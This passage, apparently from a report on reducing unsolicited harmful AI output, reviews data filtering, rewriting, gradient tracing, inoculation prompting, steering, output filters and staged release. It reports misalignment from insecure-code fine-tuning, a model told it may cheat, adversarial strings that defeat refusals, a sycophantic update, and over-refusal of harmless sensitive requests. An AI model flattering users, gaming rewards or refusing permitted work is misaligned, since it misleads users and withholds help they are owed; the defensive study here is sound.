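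Neither these figures nor counts of reported incidents give the share of ordinary conversations in which a model produces harmful output that the user didn't ask for. A developer could estimate it by having people read a random sample of flagged replies along with the messages before them. Suppose reviewers read 400 of GPT-5.4's replies flagged for harassment and found that the user had not asked for anything abusive in 20 of them. The rate of unsolicited harassment would then be 5% of 63.4 per 100,000 replies, or about 3 per 100,000, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.4 either way.

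## How is it reduced?

Developers can change the training data or the training method. Operators can steer or check a model's replies and limit how many people a faulty version reaches. These measures cost money, weaken other abilities or block harmless replies. Many published tests use harmful requests, so they provide only indirect evidence about harm that no user asked for.

### Filtering the training data

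The simplest remedy is to remove harmful text before pretraining. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this by training language models with 1.5 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web pages. A classifier gave each document a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed every document above a threshold. The table compares the resulting models with one trained on all the data.

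| Threshold | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, but it removed 39% of the data and made the model worse at recognising toxic text. Question answering also got worse, and some of that loss may come from having less data. A list of banned words worked less well than the classifier, cutting toxic output by 26% and removing 21% of the data.

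Filtering for quality improved most question answering but raised toxic output by 7% to 11%. Well-written text can still contain profanity. The books in another collection the researchers examined, for example, scored high for both quality and profanity.

An experiment with images gives a less encouraging result for neutral prompts. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures, such as nudity or violence. They gave each version 9,000 prompts that invited unsafe pictures and 1,000 harmless prompts.

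| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe output, inviting prompts | Unsafe output, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% (the original data) | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality, and it clearly helped when the prompt invited harm. It made no visible difference with harmless prompts, but the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 0.9 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a drop from 1% to 0.5%. The researchers also say that a 1% rate is about the level of the classifier's own errors. Most of their experiments used pictures from other image generators, and the classifier did not look for stereotypes. Wolfe and colleagues found sexualised pictures of girls generated from prompts that gave only an age and a sex, so harmless wording does not always prevent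 harmful output.

Even the generator trained without unsafe pictures produced some, probably because it could combine safe elements into an unsafe scene. Replacing the usual text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe meanings, lowered the unsafe rate across all 10,000 prompts from 16.6% to 9.6%. Fine-tuning the original generator on attractive, entirely safe pictures raised its rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. A developer who tests only before fine-tuning would miss that increase.

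Nudity and sexual content depended most on the training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with them. Current practice focuses on nudity and sexual content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one developer's account of its language model, describes removing sexual content, sensitive personal data, and duplicate passages that the model might memorise. The developer plans to add filters for other specific harms later.

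A filter that removes whole documents also discards harmless text around an offensive sentence, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens. It also cites a language model whose training data had been filtered by document to remove dangerous technical knowledge. That model was ten times as resistant to later harmful fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that such models resisted even training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Insults are probably harder to prevent by filtering, since a model can assemble one from ordinary words.

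### Rewriting harmful text or keeping some of it

A model that has never seen harmful text may not learn how to respond to it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, therefore changed most of the harmful text instead of deleting it:

1. Two classifiers scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher score.
2. A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
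3. Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then essays on why such requests are wrong.
4. The researchers inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, the software compares several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the tag.

Researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights, gave them ordinary safety training, and then fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the maths training.

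| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral essays added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | About 8% |

Before the maths problems, all the models had rates near zero, so a test at that stage would have missed the differences. Adding the tags only in fine-tuning was much less effective, with a rate of about 30%. The method requires generating 100 billion tokens of new text and uses extra computation for every reply. The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its test on 300 harmless requests found none.

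The timing of safety data may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports better results in ordinary use when the data is added at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of 3,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts.

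| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Preference training | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text before treatment, but less toxic after any of the treatments. According to the researchers, a model that sees few examples of toxicity represents it with a pattern of activity that overlaps with unrelated ideas. They argue that more examples make the pattern more distinct, so later training or steering can suppress it with less damage. In support of this, simple classifiers identified toxic text from the model's internal activity slightly better after the model was trained on 4chan. With steering, the benefit of adding toxic data peaked when it made up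 about 10% of the training data.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Longpre's team measured models straight after pretraining, and at that stage Li and Chen's models also became more toxic with more toxic data. The benefit of exposure appears only after later treatment. Exposure also helped in Maini's experiment, where the model trained on everything did better than the one trained only on the safest documents. Maini's team used a different measure, however, counting successful harmful requests, while the other two teams measured toxic text.

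Researchers still disagree about whether a model should be trained on harmful text in its original form. Maini's results support rewriting it, but Li, Chen and colleagues did not include rewritten text in their main comparison. Training one model on 4chan posts and another on rewritten versions of the same posts, then treating both models identically, would test this directly. Both studies used small models, so the best share of toxic text in a large model's training data is unknown.

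### Tracing harm back to training examples

Some fine-tuning data makes a model less safe even though it contains nothing offensive, so a content filter cannot find it. In October 2026, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tried to find such data by its effect on the model. A training example's gradient lists how the loss would change with each weight, and so describes how training on that example would change the model. The researchers compared these gradients with those of harmful answers:

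score of a training example = average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of the harmful answers.

A high score means training on the example would move the weights in much the same direction as training on the harmful answers. Full gradients are too large to store for a big dataset, so the researchers used gradients from only the last four blocks of the model and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers.

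They first tried the method on Betley's secure and insecure code, using two models that had become misaligned after training on the insecure code. In random pairs of one secure and one insecure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model (chance is 50%). Because the harmful answers came from models that were already misaligned, this test is better evidence that the method can explain a fault than that it can predict one.

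The researchers then scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, against a collection of unsafe answers. This took about an hour on eight graphics chips. They removed the highest-scoring 20% and trained several models on the rest. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded when an attacker added a string of characters designed to defeat the model's refusals.

| Model | All the data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by a language model that judged the content | 20% removed by gradient |
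|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative, because Qwen's rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%. For the largest model, removing examples at random achieved almost half of the improvement. Ordinary abilities and over-refusal mostly stayed about the same. Over-refusal was already high, with Qwen refusing about 65% of harmless but sensitive test requests with or without the filter.

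The removed examples included failed attempts to run programs, simple coding tasks and the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" The filter also removed about 40% of the examples from two collections of safety data, including some plain refusals. It is hard to see why removing refusals would make a model safer. Reddy and colleagues describe the patterns they found as only suggestive. They tested attacks but not neutral prompts, so it is still unclear whether the method reduces unsolicited harm.

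### Preference training

Developers use preference training to make good answers more likely than bad ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this with a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, the method in Li and Chen's table, learns directly from pairs of answers. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(good)/ρ(good)) − ln(π(bad)/ρ(bad))]),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, ρ is the probability before this training, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

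At the start, π and ρ are equal, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training makes the good answer twice as likely and the bad one half as likely. The expression in brackets becomes ln 2 − ln 0.5, or about 1.39, so σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

To train a model directly against unsolicited abuse, developers should include some comparison pairs in which one answer to a neutral prompt is abusive. Such pairs rarely arise naturally. If a model insults a user once in 50 million replies, people who compare its ordinary answers will almost never see an insult to reject. The developer has to write the abusive answers, provoke the model into producing them, or hope that training on other prompts also prevents abuse on neutral ones.

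The method also seems to suppress harmful behaviour more than it removes it. Li, Chen and colleagues cite work in which preference training left the mechanism that produces toxic text intact but bypassed it. This would help explain why later training on harmless material such as maths can bring harmful behaviour back.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a model from generalising broadly from bad training examples. The developer adds an instruction to each example that calls for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out when people use the model. Because the bad answers follow the instruction, training is less likely to change how the model behaves without it. Betley had a similar effect by framing requests for insecure code as being for a class, as did Anthropic by telling a model it was allowed to cheat.

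In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on insecure code with the "evil" instruction no longer showed emergent misalignment when they had no system prompt or a standard one about being helpful, honest and harmless. But the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some extent.

"You write secure code" did too, which is more worrying because an operator could reasonably give that instruction to a programming assistant. The operator's customers might then receive hostile replies that neither they nor the operator wanted. A developer who uses this method should therefore test the model with many ordinary system prompts, especially ones that resemble the training data.

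### Persona vectors and steering

Steering works on a model's internal activity instead of its instructions. For a trait such as flattery, a developer can have the model answer the same questions once while flattering the user and once while being frank, and then compute

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

The vector is a list of numbers, like the assistant axis that Lu and colleagues used. A developer can measure how far a reply moves along it, or look for training examples that would push the model in that direction. The developer can also change the activity while the model writes:

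new activity = old activity − α × vector,

where α sets the strength. This is activation steering. Li, Chen and colleagues used a version of it that acts on 30 attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier words. They chose the heads whose activity best separated toxic text from harmless text.

Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity, but it made the model much worse at predicting ordinary web text. The untreated clean model had an average loss of 2.60 per token on this text, which corresponds to a typical probability of 7.4% for the actual next token. With 4chan data and weak steering, the loss was 2.65, or 7.1%. With strong steering, it was 3.23, or 4.0%.

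A developer can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. If the vector already pushes the model towards flattery, the model can fit flattering examples with less change to its weights. Inoculation prompting works in a similar way, but uses a written instruction instead of a vector.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) compared four such defences: steering during training, inoculation prompting, changing the reward, and removing individual tokens. The researchers added examples of an unwanted trait to a small part of the preference-training data, then tried to keep the trait from appearing in the finished model. All four methods reduced the trait substantially, though the amount varied with the trait and the method. Removing tokens was less reliable for broad traits, presumably because a trait such as a condescending tone is not confined to a few particular words.

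Removing one direction will not necessarily work against every kind of misalignment. When Li and Dai's team removed the direction linked to insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice, its answers got worse. Adjusting the pace of fine-tuning alone does not seem to be enough either, judging by Zhang's experiments with learning rate schedules. But Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activity on a question before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers were afterwards. A developer could use this to choose which questions to test most thoroughly.

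### Safe Latent Diffusion

Friedrich and colleagues list Safe Latent Diffusion among the methods that steer an image generator while it works. At each step, a diffusion model normally predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the guidance scale exaggerates the difference. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, based on a text that names unwanted content such as nudity and violence. In simplified form,

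noise to remove = u + s × [(p − u) − m × (h − u)],

where u is the prediction without a prompt, p is the prediction with the user's prompt, h is the prediction with the unwanted text, and s is the guidance scale. The value of m sets the strength of the correction, and it drops to zero where the prompt is not leading towards the unwanted content.

Suppose u is 0, p is 1, h is 0.8 and s is 7.5 for one number in the picture. Ordinary guidance gives 7.5. With m at 1, the result is 7.5 × (1 − 0.8), or 1.5, so the picture moves much less in a direction that the prompt and the unwanted text share.

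The method suits unsolicited harm because the correction depends on what the picture is becoming, not whether the prompt contains a suspicious word. It needs no retraining, but each step takes an extra prediction. It can only correct what the text names, so it would not make a generator show more women scientists. A strong setting may also spoil legitimate pictures, such as a medical illustration.

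Anyone who downloads a model can switch off a safeguard like this, so Friedrich and colleagues consider changes to the training data more durable. This weakness matters more for misuse than for unsolicited harm, because a user who does not want violent pictures has no reason to switch off the safeguard.

### Output filters and over-refusal

Training requires a lot of computing power, large datasets and access to the model, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out. A bank that rents a chatbot has none of these, but it can use an output filter to check replies before customers see them. The filter is usually a classifier that scores each reply and blocks any that score above a threshold. Some other methods change the reply as the model writes it. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes one that adjusts the numbers representing the prompt, without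 changing the model's weights.

The choice of threshold is a trade-off between missed harm and over-refusal. The table gives invented results for a million replies, 100 of them harmful. The last two columns add up the total cost as

cost = harmful replies missed × w + harmless replies blocked,

where w is the number of wrongly blocked replies that the operator considers as bad as one missed harmful reply.

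| Threshold | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies blocked | Cost if w = 100 | Cost if w = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 20,000 | 20,500 | 22,500 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5,000 | 6,500 | 12,500 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 500 | 4,500 | 20,500 |
| 0.99 | 70 | 50 | 7,050 | 35,050 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.9 if w is 100 and 0.5 if w is 500. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 would stop ten more harmful replies but block 15,000 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if one harmful reply is at least as bad as 1,500 blocked harmless ones. That might be true for a toy for small children, but probably not for a tool for crime novelists.

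A filter is more likely to block harmless replies to people who write about grief, abuse or illness, because they use many of the words it associates with harm. The operator should therefore measure false alarms separately for these conversations.

When the software blocks a reply to a neutral prompt, it can generate another one instead of refusing the user. The new reply will usually be harmless, and if the first was blocked by mistake, the user only waits a little longer. This is less useful against misuse, because a new reply to the same request may well be harmful too.

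It also works less well with the rare neutral prompts that often lead to harm. Suppose half the replies to such a prompt are harmful, and the filter catches 85% of harmful replies and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. If the software keeps generating replies until one passes, about 13% of the replies users see will still be harmful. Showing a plain error message after one or two blocked replies would be safer.

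The text a filter displays in place of blocked output also matters, as the soft toy's message about killing shows. A filter that checks only wording will miss the false claim that the teacher was arrested.

### Staged release and rollback

Some faults will get past all these measures. In a staged release, the company first gives a new version to a small random group of users and compares its replies with those of the old version over the same period.

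Releasing an update to a small share of users first can limit the harm it does before the company detects a problem. Suppose a chatbot produces 100 million replies a day, and an update raises the rate of harmful replies from one in a million to one in 100,000. If everyone gets the update at once, it produces 1,000 harmful replies a day. If 1% of users get it, it produces 10 a day, compared with one a day from the old version for the same number of users. If monitoring finds a tenth of the harmful replies, the company should find about seven in the first week, compared with fewer than one from the old version. By then the update has produced about 70 harmful replies, compared with 7,000 after a full release.

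The method depends on measuring the right thing. A wider trial that relied on users' ratings would probably not have stopped OpenAI's sycophantic update. A short trial would also miss harm that develops over weeks of conversation.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version. The company has to keep earlier versions of the weights, the system prompt and the surrounding software, because a change to any of them may have caused the fault. OpenAI and xAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update and Grok's faulty instructions because they ran their models on their own servers. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

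Changes to a model's instructions need the same precautions as new models. If xAI had released its change to Grok's prompt in stages, most users would have kept the old prompt while xAI compared it with the new one, which made Grok write about South Africa.

### Which measures reach which causes

The table pairs the causes from earlier sections with the measures most likely to help. Some pairings are inferences from how a fault arises, because few researchers have tested these measures on neutral prompts.

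| Cause | Measures that can reach it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive or sexual material in pretraining data | Filtering or rewriting the data, preference training, steering, output filters | Later fine-tuning can undo part of the benefit |
| Unbalanced pictures of people | Rebalanced data, corrections that take the context into account | A crude correction creates new errors |
| Invented claims about people | Tests that penalise wrong guesses, checks against reliable sources | Filters that judge wording miss calm falsehoods |
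| A faulty reward | Tests for the specific side effect, staged release, rollback | Users may like the harmful behaviour |
| Bad examples in fine-tuning | Gradient tracing, inoculation prompting, steering during training | Certain prompts can bring the behaviour back |
| Software bugs | Staged release, monitoring, rollback | Some bugs come and go |
| Faulty system prompts | Review, tests with parts of the prompt removed, staged release, rollback | An instruction can affect unrelated subjects |
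| Jokes or errors in retrieved pages | Limits on sources, checks of the answer against the source | Reputable pages can be misread |
| Long conversations | Session limits, repeated safety instructions, steering towards the assistant character | Session limits also end harmless conversations |
| Harmful steps by an agent | Restricted access, a person's approval before irreversible actions | Frequent approvals slow the work and invite careless clicks |
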